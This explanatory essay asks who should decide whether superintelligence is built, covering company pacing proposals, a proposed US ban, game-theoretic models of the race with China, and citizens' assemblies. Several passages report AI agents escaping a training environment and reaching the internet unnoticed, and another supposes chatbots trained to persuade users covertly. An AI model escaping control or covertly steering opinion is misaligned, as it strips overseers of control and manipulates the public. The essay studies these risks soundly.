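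Companies are now challenging that limit. The Irish Times' *Recent advances in human embryo gene editing raise more questions* (June 2026) reported on a newer technique that may make it possible to engineer embryos. By September, the New York startup Origin Genomics was trying to show that the benefits outweigh the risks (Stein, 2026, *Making gene-edited babies is illegal*). Another company, Preventive, worked in secret for months towards the birth of an edited baby, according to a Wall Street Journal report excerpted in AllSides' *Gene-Edited Humans Are Official Reality*. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, is one of Preventive's backers.

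### Where superintelligence is easier or harder to stop

| | Recombinant DNA in 1976 | GM crops in 2003 | Embryo editing | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of an attempt | A specialised university laboratory | Years of breeding and field trials | Perhaps a few thousand dollars for a procedure, after costly research | Data centres that cost billions |
| Secrecy | Low, since academics wanted to publish | Low, since crops grow in open fields | High, since a clinic can work unnoticed | High for methods, lower for large data centres |
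| Speed of spread | One laboratory at a time | One growing season at a time | Over generations | Possibly within days, by copying software |
| Commercial stakes during the debate | Small | Large for a few seed companies | Fairly small so far | Enormous for some of the world's richest companies |

The high cost of building superintelligence makes it easier to stop. He Jiankui needed only a small team and a few willing couples to edit the genes of human embryos, so scientific norms could not stop him and the authorities prosecuted him only afterwards. A company building superintelligence would need as much electricity as a small city, which is harder to hide. This advantage may shrink as better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given result.

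Undark describes a talk in which a biotechnology entrepreneur thought that a well-funded team could implant edited embryos within 12 to 24 months. Three professional bodies, however, estimated that researchers would need much more than a decade to understand the risks. This gap is an example of the Collingridge dilemma. But a mistake with one embryo would harm one child and perhaps some descendants, and everyone else would have decades to respond, whereas people might have no time to respond to a mistake with a superintelligence.

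The largest difference between these earlier cases and superintelligence may be commercial stakes. The researchers who paused experiments in 1974 had no products to sell and no shareholders, and Cambridge made its rules before biotechnology companies moved in. Collingridge argued that controlling a technology becomes expensive as it matures, but by then people at least know what it does. Companies have already invested enough in superintelligence to make stopping expensive, while the effects people would need to know about to decide whether to stop are still unknown.

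## What companies and governments have done with the question

The largest AI companies, which had invested heavily in superintelligence, spent the autumn of 2026 calling for limits on how fast anyone could build it. Two members of Congress proposed a ban. The actions of companies and legislatures are a better guide to the obstacles than their statements about public involvement, although some of those actions reflect surprisingly well on them.

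### The companies' proposals on pace

In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies must improve their models more slowly. He wrote that AI had been advancing so fast since about the summer that work on preventing harm needed time to catch up. Two days later, Gibson (2026) reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that other company heads, including Sam Altman and Elon Musk, had joined the call.

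Amodei's essay is about when to build, not whether. He thinks that not building AI would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers. In a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejects the idea that AI is a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He argues that developers and governments can change the odds, so people should ask how to build AI as well as whether to. He is right that the odds aren't fixed, but somebody still has to decide whether the best achievable odds are good enough. If careful work cut a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe to 10 per cent, somebody would still have to consent to the remaining 10 per cent.

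The sequel proposes five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators with employee-level access, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing in general. Mowshowitz (2026) discusses each of them in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. The public would have a say, through its elected representatives, on safeguards and speed rather than on whether to build superintelligence. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts, rather than argues, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

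OpenAI went further on 30 November, when Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future, as reported by Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. No other statement by a frontier company's leaders comes as close to accepting that superintelligence perhaps should not be built. But loss of control is the only reason they give for stopping. Their commitment doesn't address objections that apply even to an obedient superintelligence, such as not wanting a world without work. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, the text of the proposal, also calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

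Altman and Brockman want laboratories to agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, and a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each one. Downes's commentary *People must remain in control of the future* (2026) calls this "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". That seems too harsh, since a company might be unable to show that its safeguards were adequate. But Constantin says the proposal doesn't specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

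They also write that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. This gives the public a larger role than Amodei's essays do, but it assumes that AI should exceed human intelligence, and many people would say it shouldn't. In an earlier post, summarised by The Decoder, Altman, Brockman and their then colleague Ilya Sutskever wanted people to set the limits and goals of such systems democratically. The Decoder reported that in June 2026 Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for an international body that could slow development. The same month, OpenAI published a blueprint for "democratic governance", which the Institute for Security and Technology describes as a plan to write several state laws on AI into federal law. Congress can pass such a law without consulting the public about superintelligence.

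### Limits that voters could understand

The proposed limits depend on a measure called perplexity, which Pachocki had recommended a week earlier, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. It measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Here each p is the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. If a model gave the next three words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the product is 1/64 and the perplexity is 4, which means the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. A lower perplexity is better.

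On 4 December Anthropic's chief science officer replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's scores and offered to work on shared measures, but pointed out that perplexity ignores reinforcement learning, the later training stage in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. Perplexity therefore misses much of what makes a model capable, and companies could game it. A limit on perplexity would also push them towards more reinforcement learning, which the limit doesn't cover.

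The scale also has no point that corresponds to human ability. In a 2022 experiment by Buck Shlegeris and colleagues, even fairly small language models predicted the next word better than people did, though nobody would call those models superintelligent. Perplexity alone therefore can't show how much smarter than people a system is.

Few voters could say whether a limit should be 4 or 3.5, and an assembly that had to choose would probably defer to the engineers. But Pachocki proposed tying each limit to how well people can understand and monitor AI, a condition voters could judge much more easily. An assembly could ask whether any company should train a system whose behaviour nobody can monitor, then leave scientists to work out which systems those are.

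### Competition between companies

Several heads of AI companies have said they would slow down if others did. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, collects examples from early 2026. Hassabis said he would support a pause if he knew other companies and countries were pausing too, and Amodei was "absolutely in favor of trying" on similar terms. No company would pause first if they all set this condition. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* describes Altman taking employees through three proposals the industry had discussed, and predicts that OpenAI will find it very hard to get every frontier developer to agree.

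One can also doubt the motives behind the call for a slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that when Amodei made the call, Anthropic was ahead in the race, preparing to sell shares to the public, and telling people that its potential market was worth $30 trillion. If everybody slows down equally, the leader stays in front. Karpf accepts Amodei's point that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but concludes that the industry shouldn't police itself. A wish to protect a lead would explain Anthropic's position better than it explains why Altman and Musk, who were behind, supported the same idea.

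The best evidence that companies can stop despite competition comes from OpenAI. According to Constantin, the company says it temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models in September because an AI agent had got out of a closed training environment, and that this came "at a real competitive cost". Earlier that month, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders had listed promises by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI to stop or pause if their models became too dangerous, and complained that none of the companies had taken meaningful steps to keep them. OpenAI's pause partly answers this complaint, although it came only after an agent had escaped, and pausing to fix a safety problem is much easier than abandoning the goal of building superintelligence.

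### The argument from rivalry with China

A single law could slow all the American companies at once, which would largely solve the problem of competition between them. It couldn't slow a Chinese laboratory. The case against waiting is therefore strongest when it concerns countries:

- Premise: If American companies stop, Chinese companies will continue.
- Premise: A superintelligence under an authoritarian government would be at least as likely to cause a catastrophe, and could make that government's power permanent.
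- Conclusion: It would be worse for American companies to stop alone than to continue.

Amodei made a version of this argument in January 2026. According to Semafor, he wrote that democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. OpenAI adds that models from around the world, including ones anyone can download, will increasingly approach the abilities of today's most advanced models, so a pause by the leading developers wouldn't keep dangerous abilities from others for long.

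An invented example shows when the argument works. Count a good outcome under a democracy as 1, a good outcome under an authoritarian government as 0.5, and a catastrophe as 0. Hurried development carries a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe, whoever does it. If the United States races and wins, the expected result is 0.8. If it pauses and China doesn't overtake, the risk falls to 10 per cent and the result is 0.9. If China does overtake, the result is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. With q as the chance that China overtakes during the pause, pausing is better when

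0.9 × (1 − q) + 0.4 × q > 0.8

which means that q must be below 20 per cent. Anyone who wants America to stop alone has to explain why the chance is that small. The example is generous to racing, since it assumes that a racing America always wins. If China would win a fifth of the time anyway, racing is worth only 0.72, and pausing is better as long as q is below 36 per cent.

The risk of catastrophe matters even more. Suppose that hurried development would guarantee an American win but carry an 80 per cent risk of catastrophe, and that a pause would cut the risk to 40 per cent. Pausing is then better unless China's chance of overtaking is above 80 per cent, because winning has little value if the technology will probably kill everyone. Much of the disagreement about China therefore comes from disagreement about how dangerous superintelligence is.

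The argument also applies only to one country stopping alone. If both countries waited, the result in the first example would be 0.9, better than anything America could get by racing. Whether each could trust the other to keep such an agreement is a separate problem. Amodei also wants export controls on the chips that Chinese companies need. If the controls work, they lengthen America's lead and give it more time for a pause.

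Rivalry also leaves less time to consult anyone. The Cambridge council's review of recombinant DNA delayed research by about seven months, and a government that believed it was only a few months ahead of its rivals might consider even a citizens' assembly too slow. But an assembly can meet while companies keep working, so time pressure is a reason to start one early rather than skip it.

### The Sanders–Casar bill

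Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). He and Casar announced a bill to ban it on 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI released its model Astra, and unveiled the bill on 23 September. Barrett's *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026) notes that technology executives were also urging the United Nations to act at the time.

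Besides the permanent ban, the bill would pause development of the most advanced AI until a new cabinet-level department had written safety rules. Companies would then need federal approval to deploy such systems. The department would monitor the systems, have dangerous abilities removed and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. A person who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, about the same as for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company could face a "corporate death penalty". The United States would also seek international agreements and use export controls to prevent superintelligence elsewhere.

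The bill's definition of superintelligence could cause trouble. The summary by Sanders and Casar covers any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Most people would call that AGI, and a prosecutor could argue that some existing systems already qualify. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) gives the test as exceeding human ability, which would cover fewer systems. The 3 September announcement also includes systems that can subvert shutdown commands in the ban, whereas under the later summary the department would have that ability removed. People who could face prison under the bill, and voters who are polled about it, need to know which version applies.

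Data for Progress, a polling firm, asked over 1,300 likely voters about the proposal. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reports that 68 per cent supported it and 25 per cent opposed it, and that even among Republicans 63 per cent supported it. But the question combined a temporary pause with a permanent ban, so the poll is weak evidence of support for the ban itself. Someone who strongly wanted the pause might have accepted the ban along with it. When Bryson Gillette asked about superhuman AI on its own, only 30 per cent thought nobody should ever develop it.

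Some employees of AI companies also endorsed the bill. In a statement that Cappelletti quotes, Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote that superintelligence could turn out very well or very badly and that people shouldn't gamble on it. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, considered an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the present course. Both spoke for themselves, but their support makes it harder to dismiss the ban as the work of people who don't understand the technology.

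The bill is unlikely to pass. Cappelletti gives it "long odds" in a Republican-controlled Congress that has struggled to agree even on milder rules, and President Trump has resisted calls for more oversight, including those from Amodei, Altman and Musk. Most voters rank other issues above AI, so members of Congress risk little by not acting on the bill. If it hasn't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, Sanders and Casar would have to reintroduce it.

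Sanders says that "the American people and people throughout the world must determine" the future of humanity, but the bill, as legislation normally does, already contains the answer he wants them to give. The obstacle is that Congress does not have to vote. Companies can continue without permission, so a member who thinks superintelligence should go ahead never has to defend that view.

In Britain, more than 100 members of the two houses of Parliament have backed a campaign by the nonprofit ControlAI for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. Many are peers, who don't need to win elections and can take up an issue that few voters rank highly. But backing the campaign doesn't commit them to vote for a ban, and a British ban couldn't stop the companies leading AI development.

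### Money in elections

Leading the Future started in 2025 with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour the AI industry's policies and oppose those who don't. Fortune (2026) reported that by April 2026 Brockman was its biggest donor, and that observers considered Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, a force behind it. Seven months later, Brockman and Altman were proposing limits on superintelligence. These activities aren't necessarily inconsistent, since a person can want a few national rules and oppose stricter ones. But their spending to defeat particular candidates is evidence, alongside their published proposals, of which rules OpenAI's leaders would accept.

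The best-known target is Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, a state law on the safety of frontier AI. Gold describes him as a top target of the AI industry in his failed bid for Congress. We can't tell from one defeat whether the money caused it, because candidates lose for many reasons and Bores had strong opponents. Still, a group with a $100 million fund that spends $10 million against one candidate can influence many other politicians, because every member of Congress can see what happened. The advertisements don't have to mention AI, so voters may never learn that the ads were part of an argument about it.

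In February 2026, Anthropic announced that it was giving $20 million to the other side, through Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards. This makes the contest less one-sided, but AI companies are now financing both camps, and neither camp is campaigning for a ban on superintelligence. Candidates can also succeed without the industry's approval. William Lawrence, who wants a pause on the development of AI models, won the Democratic nomination for a House seat in Michigan partly by appealing to fears about data centres, according to Common Dreams. Data centres give opponents of AI a local issue that people vote on, though someone who objects to a noisy data centre nearby may have no opinion about superintelligence.

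### Governments that asked for comments

Governments sometimes ask the public for comments on AI. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) compared three such requests, looking at who replied, what information people received beforehand and what the governments did with the answers. It concluded that policymakers "are not really listening".

| | United States | Colombia | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
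| Subject | AI models that anyone can download and modify | A roadmap for adopting AI ethically and sustainably | Safe and responsible AI |
| Open for comment | 20 February to 27 March 2024 | 29 January to 6 February 2024 | 1 June to 4 August 2023 |
| Submissions | 326 | 73 | 510 |
| Submissions per million people | About 1 | About 1.4 | About 19 |
| Largest group | Individuals, 74% | Academics, 57.5% | Individuals, 36% of published submissions |
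| Result | A report that didn't show what the comments had changed | A final roadmap six days after comments closed | A response linking comments to planned measures |

The American request contained nine main questions and 52 sub-questions, and many people answered only a few of them. Colombia's ministry released its draft two days before the consultation opened but didn't attach it to the announcement, and one respondent had trouble finding it. The ministry told Aaronson and Moreno that its technical team had carefully analysed the comments and included relevant ones in the final version. But Aaronson and Moreno found that the final roadmap kept the draft's structure and content, with no changes marked.

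Australia did much better, and its case is the best evidence that a government can do more than collect comments. The government held roundtables and an online town hall with 345 participants, then published a report on what people had told it. It also set up a temporary expert group after submissions asked for specialist oversight. Aaronson and Moreno still don't count Australia as responsive, arguing that no government really changed its policies because of the comments. This seems a little harsh, since the expert group was a visible result.

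More people may also have taken part in Australia because the consultation overlapped with an official report on "Robodebt", a scheme that had unlawfully used automated calculations to demand welfare money back from vulnerable people. If people speak up mainly after a technology has hurt somebody, a consultation on superintelligence would get little attention until it was too late to be useful.

Even with better publicity, the comments would still come only from people who chose to send them, and the British debate on GM crops showed how much such people can differ from everyone else. The governments had also chosen the subject beforehand. Colombians could comment on how their country should adopt AI, and Americans on whether developers should release certain models for anyone to use, but none of the three governments asked whether companies should build more capable models.

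### What the companies keep to themselves

People can't weigh a risk properly if those who want to take it hold most of the evidence. Until late 2026, outsiders could only guess how quickly the leading companies' basic models were improving, and Kaplan admits that laboratories rarely share this kind of data. Companies also know what their unreleased models can do. A citizens' assembly that tested the chatbots on sale would be judging older and weaker systems than those in development, and might reasonably but wrongly conclude that superintelligence was a distant problem.

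Sometimes the companies don't know what their systems are doing either. According to the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover that more than 1,000 of its agents had reached the internet and were exchanging messages. A law requiring companies to publish what they knew wouldn't have helped during those two weeks.

Employees' opinions are another kind of hidden evidence. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September and had also worked at OpenAI, said that many people in the industry privately fear superhuman systems could "kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who helps lead Anthropic's alignment research, replied publicly that the risk from present models is low, but he put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years above 10 per cent. Common Dreams quotes several other researchers who agreed with Coxon. Those who chose to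 speak may be more worried than their colleagues. An anonymous survey of each company's staff would show how common their view is.

Companies have good reasons for some secrecy. Instructions for making a virus or breaking into a bank would be dangerous if published, and nobody expects a company to publish the model itself. Commercial secrecy is harder to justify when the subject is a risk to everyone, and companies have been more willing to relax it than one might expect. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's scores gave competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but thought the need for shared safety measures mattered more. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thanks the company for accepting a real disadvantage and quotes Kokotajlo's remark that this was "more than Anthropic did". Anthropic published its own scores a few days later.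 So competition can sometimes encourage openness, at least when critics compare companies in public.

The companies still decide what to disclose, and the number they chose means little to most people. Anyone deciding whether superintelligence should exist would learn more from a list of serious incidents, the abilities of unreleased models and the companies' own estimates of the danger. No mini-public on AI seems to have had the Cambridge review board's power to request internal reports. Amodei's proposed evaluators, who would have the same access as an employee, could collect this evidence for the public if the law let them publish it without the company's approval.

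### Debating AI through AI

Many people would now prepare for a debate about superintelligence by asking a chatbot, probably one built by a company with an interest in the outcome. Experiments have shown that conversations with chatbots can change people's political opinions, so the company could influence the debate without advertising.

A company could also train a chatbot to persuade covertly, for example by slipping arguments against a ban into its advice on other subjects. Users might not notice, and outsiders would struggle to detect it because the conversations are private.

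Suppose one persuasive conversation about superintelligence moved opinion by 20 percentage points among the people who had it. If one voter in ten had such a conversation, national opinion would move by two points, enough to decide a close referendum. If all 40 members of a citizens' assembly had one, and votes moved as much as opinions, about eight votes could change. The real effect could be much smaller, but many people have no firm opinion on superintelligence and might be easier to persuade than on a familiar subject.

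A chatbot can persuade people without deceiving them, for example by giving them a relevant fact they didn't know, as a briefing would. It can also answer a shy person's questions late at night, when no expert is available. But an effective argument may be unsound, and a listener may not be able to tell.

Organisers of an assembly could let its members use two chatbots, one instructed to argue for building superintelligence and the other against. They could publish all the conversations so that scientists could correct mistakes. If the chatbots argue equally well, their influence should roughly cancel out. Independent researchers would have to test beforehand whether they do, because a company could train its model, deliberately or not, to make a weaker case for stopping the company's own work.

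## Proposals for deciding the question together

Calls for a public say on superintelligence seldom come with a plan. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, wants any new arrangement to be representative, transparent and accountable, and complains that few people have described a more democratic alternative. Existing plans mostly combine chatbots, which can reach a billion people, with citizens' assemblies, whose members have time to think. None of these processes would have the legal power to stop a company unless governments granted it.

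### Landemore's three tiers

*Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023) called for a global citizens' assembly alongside local ones. By August 2026, Landemore still thought this was the best approach but feared it was too late to start with it. Landemore now proposes starting with whatever people can organise fastest and adding slower stages as long as time allows.

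In the fast stage, AI companies would use their chatbots to ask users what they want the technology to do for them, "if anything", what it should never be allowed to do, and who should govern it. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI each have roughly a billion monthly users, so hundreds of millions of people could answer in the same week. AI models would turn the answers into a draft statement within months, with regional disagreements reported instead of averaged away.

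Next, people would deliberate together online in real time, with AI facilitators, to test the draft, replace parts of it and correct the reasons the models gave. Finally, every country would hold local and national assemblies, ideally with referendums, and a global assembly would use the results to ratify, amend or replace the earlier text. This would take several years. If superintelligence looked imminent before then, the world would at least have the draft.

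The consultation's enormous reach wouldn't make it representative. Suppose that one person in eight uses a chatbot, and that 30 per cent of users and 60 per cent of everyone else oppose building superintelligence. About 56 per cent of people worldwide would then oppose it (0.125 × 30 + 0.875 × 60), but the consultation would find only 30 per cent opposed, however many users answered. Weighting the answers by age and country would help only if those factors explained why some people avoid chatbots.

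Landemore admits that a document produced this way would have limited legitimacy. She defends it on the grounds that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women's participation, and later generations corrected the exclusion instead of discarding the constitutions. This is a fair argument for a text about how AI should behave, but a much weaker one for a decision to build superintelligence, because the excluded women could still campaign for change afterwards and people excluded from this decision might not be able to.

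The summaries may also distort people's views. Landemore cites an Economist investigation that compared the apparent values of 25 leading AI models with those of survey respondents in 88 countries. The models often held more extreme values than the average respondent, and some were more secular or individualist than any society on Earth. They also tended to narrow the range of moral disagreement. If a Nigerian pastor objected that creating a superior mind is a sin, such a model might summarise the objection as a safety concern.

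Landemore suggests having several models debate the draft, since their disagreements would leave a record others could examine. But a few companies would still control all the models, and the debate wouldn't expose a bias they all share. A simpler check would be to give people in each region a random sample of the original answers and ask them whether the summary matches.

She proposes a "global constitution for AI", for which the public would mainly be asked what AI is for. Someone could answer that AI should never surpass human beings, but a model might list this as one restriction among dozens in a document about how to use AI. Organisers who want to know whether people would accept superintelligence have to ask that separately.

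### A stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma?

A worldwide verdict against superintelligence would achieve little if each company and country kept racing for fear of the others. In a September 2026 essay, Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, argue that this fear is easier to overcome than people think. They compare the race to Jean-Jacques Rousseau's stag hunt, in which a group of hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays at their post. Any hunter can leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal, and then the stag escapes. Nobody prefers the hare, so a hunter takes it only after losing faith in the others.

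Here the stag is a slowdown long enough to make AI safe, and the hare is a temporary lead. With two players, the payoffs might look like this (A's payoff comes first):

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

A does better by matching B's choice, getting 4 rather than 3 if B holds back and 2 rather than 0 if B races. So A's choice depends on how far A trusts B to hold back. If p is the probability that B holds back, then holding back is worth 4p to A, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Holding back is better when p is above two-thirds.

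If racing against a rival who holds back earns 5 instead of 3, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. A now does better by racing, whatever B does. Racing is worth 2 + 3p, which is always more than the 4p from holding back, so A would race even if it trusted B completely. Both sides race and get 2 each, although they would get 4 each if both held back.

Whether people are in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt therefore depends on how good it would be to win alone. Suppose a shared slowdown leads to a result worth 100 to each side, with a 10 per cent risk of a catastrophe worth nothing, so its expected value is 90. Racing against a rival who holds back leads to a win worth 150, but with a higher risk of catastrophe, d, so its expected value is 150 × (1 − d). This is more than 90 if d is below 40 per cent. A player who puts d at 20 per cent is in a prisoner's dilemma, and one who puts it at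 50 per cent is in a stag hunt, even if they are in the same race.

Landemore and Tang think a shared slowdown is worth more than a lead that "might ruin everyone, the leader included". That is true for players who think catastrophe is likely enough. At the values in this example, Amodei's estimate of a 10 to 25 per cent chance would be too low. The side that is behind also has less to gain from a shared slowdown, because it would stay behind. If it values the slowdown at 60 instead of 100, it prefers to hold back only when the chance of catastrophe exceeds 64 per cent. The leader could therefore be in a stag hunt while its rival is in a prisoner's dilemma.

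Several heads of AI companies have said they would slow down if the others did. A player in either a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma has reason to say this, since in a prisoner's dilemma racing benefits a player most when the other side has agreed to hold back. Actions that require a sacrifice are better evidence. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outside evaluators the same access as employees, and OpenAI stopped some of its training in September 2026, so the stag hunt may describe at least some of the companies quite well. But trust gets harder as the number of companies grows. If there are five companies and each is 90 per cent sure of every other, the chance that all four rivals hold back is 0.9⁴, or 66 per cent, which is just short of the two-thirds needed.

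Companies in one country don't have to trust each other if a government can punish those that race. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks the US government could already, with almost no preparation, require American companies to slow down. A reader of its blog replied that no law lets anyone do this, and that passing one would take too long. If the reader is right that no such law exists, Congress could still pass one.

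No government can force the United States and China to keep an agreement, so assurance is most necessary between states. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists among the common objections that some countries are "large, scary, and hard to talk to". It is also less clear that states would prefer joint restraint to winning alone, because winning alone may be worth more to a state than to a company. If a government valued it at 300, perhaps because it expected permanent military superiority, the danger would have to be above 70 per cent for the stag hunt to apply.

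Inspection can help in both games. If inspectors could detect cheating within a month, the others would start racing again and the cheater would gain only a month's lead. This might cut the reward for cheating from 5 to 3, which would turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Landemore and Tang's proposal can therefore still work even if they have misidentified the game, provided that a month's lead isn't enough to win, though it might be enough if the AI improves itself quickly.

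### A global assembly as the witness

According to Landemore and Tang, assurance requires that somebody verify that each side is holding back and that all sides believe the witness who reports the result. The evaluators promised by Anthropic and OpenAI could do some of the verifying. But the companies engage these evaluators and set the thresholds they apply, so a rival company has little reason to be reassured, and a rival government has even less. Landemore and Tang want the witness to be a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both AI companies and national governments.

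An assembly chosen by lot has some advantages in this role. Its members have no shares in the companies and don't need to win elections. They would serve only once, and nobody could know in advance whom to bribe.

Assembly members also couldn't inspect a data centre. They could judge whether an inspector had answered a question, but would have to rely on the inspector to know whether somebody was secretly training a model. The assembly would therefore need its own technical staff, and each government would want to know who had chosen them. If both governments trusted the staff, they could read the staff's reports themselves, and if they didn't, the assembly's approval probably wouldn't change their minds. An assembly would add more by deciding what the inspectors should look for, questioning them in public and announcing whether the companies had kept to the terms.

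Independence from governments may be harder to achieve than independence from companies. In an assembly of 100 people that mirrored the world's population, about 17 members would be Chinese and four American. The US government could complain that Americans had almost no say over an industry based largely in America. It could also ask whether the Chinese members were free to disagree with their government, which would decide whether they could travel and how they were treated when they returned. Secret ballots would hide members' votes but not what they said in discussion.

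### The 2024 options paper

An attempt to build a permanent global assembly is already under way. In 2024 the organisations Connected by Data, Iswe and Kiito held online and face-to-face meetings with experts on AI and public participation, then published an options paper on global citizen deliberation about AI. Patel and Wilson (2025), in *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, describe the four steps the options paper recommends. They are to invest in deliberation at scale, create an infrastructure for learning, connect the work with social movements, and pursue "institutional docking", which presumably means attaching the assembly to bodies that would receive its conclusions.

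A permanent Global Citizens' Assembly launched in New York in September 2024, alongside a United Nations summit, with backing from countries including Brazil, Ireland and Vanuatu. Its first subject was climate change, and its organisers planned to begin on AI in early 2026. Patel directs the assembly and Wilson runs Iswe, so they were describing their own project. A related campaign, the Citizens' Track on AI, was still designing community assemblies in September 2026. It also sent the UN recommendations for including citizens in the next Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

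Patel and Wilson think that a handful of companies and state-backed laboratories control the direction of AI, and that most experiments in citizen deliberation have had no strategy for dealing with that power. They therefore want to design the assembly together with social movements, academics, the media, governments and the companies themselves. Landemore and Tang would keep the companies and governments out. A company that helped to plan an assembly might be more willing to listen to it, but could also use its influence to keep the question "should you stop?" off the agenda. One compromise is to let companies give evidence and respond to the verdict, while others choose the question.

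The movements could cause a similar problem from the other direction. According to the Social Science Research Council's *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, the campaign wants to mobilise local communities "as allies for governance reform". People who want superintelligence soon would reasonably ask whether an organiser looking for allies would hear their case fairly.

### AI agents that stand in for people

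Even a large assembly leaves nearly everyone out. In a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Weinberg (2026) suggests that AI could allow more than tens or hundreds of people to take part, but warns that democratic institutions don't yet have the capacity to govern such deliberation. In the boldest version, which Google DeepMind researchers have tested, an AI agent takes each person's place.

In the process that Anthis and colleagues designed, an AI agent interviews its owner about the issue. It then joins a discussion in which each agent sends one message per round, and another AI redrafts the policy after every round. Agents don't get tired, so a person could take part in hundreds of discussions through their agent. Agents could also study evidence that a company or government wouldn't show the public, which is one answer to the problem of company secrecy. But the owner couldn't see that evidence,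 so they couldn't tell whether the agent had drawn the right conclusion from it.

The study's participants preferred agents to having a single AI decide, though less strongly than the headline figure of 68 per cent suggests. When they compared the three methods directly on a ten-point scale, they gave direct discussion 7.6, agents 6.9 and the single AI 6.1, which puts agents only about halfway between the other two. Participants split evenly on whether they would prefer an agent or a discussion with other people. Four in five were at least moderately worried that somebody could manipulate the system, and one participant felt that their agent had been "steamrolled".

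Some of the problems came from the models. In nearly 6,000 simulated discussions, agents based on Claude Opus 5 had more influence than those based on the four other models, and agents based on Mistral Large had less. A citizen's influence could thus depend on which company supplied the agent. The researchers also had to drop 53 discussions because a model refused to talk about biological research. An agent that refused to discuss engineered viruses would poorly represent someone who opposed superintelligence mainly because it might help people make them.

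The team measured influence by how closely the group's final budget matched what the owner wanted. If an owner wanted to divide the money 40, 30, 20 and 10 between four priorities and the group settled on 30, 30, 20 and 20, the two budgets overlapped by 90 per cent. Every agent can win something when a group divides a budget, but the decision whether to build superintelligence is yes or no. If an owner wanted it never to be built, an agent that gave up that demand in return for stricter testing would have lost the only thing the owner cared about.

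People also deliberate partly to change their own minds. Participants' preferred budgets moved by 15.4 percentage points after direct discussion and by 13.9 after an agent had spoken for them, so using agents lost surprisingly little of this effect. But the topics were priorities such as data privacy, and the process took minutes rather than weekends. Someone who leaves the discussion to an agent, and never has to answer a frightened parent or a dying patient, may not think very hard about superintelligence.

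Anthis and colleagues recommend using agents as an "amplifier" of human input, not a replacement for it. In the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, Liz Barry and Joseph Gubbels criticise simulations that replace real participation with algorithmic versions of citizens. The most obvious safeguard is to let users check what their agents do. Habermolt, a debating system built in Singapore, already lets users read what their agent said and correct it at any time, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Supercooperation*.

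For a decision on superintelligence, AI agents would be most useful before an assembly meets. Millions of them could collect arguments and objections, and its human members would then decide which were convincing. The agents should not vote, especially if they run on models from a company whose future depends on the result.

### What to ask an assembly

Of the four tasks Xiyue separates, setting values and reviewing institutions suit an assembly, diagnosing technical incidents does not, and choosing emergency responses falls in between. One obstacle to diagnosis is that assemblies work slowly. Another is that telling 100 members of the public how an AI agent escaped could help someone repeat it.

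Scientists would first report on the danger of superintelligence. An assembly could then make its answer depend on that danger, for example by refusing superintelligence while independent estimates of the danger exceeded 1 per cent. It could also refuse superintelligence at any level of danger because its members wanted people to stay in charge.

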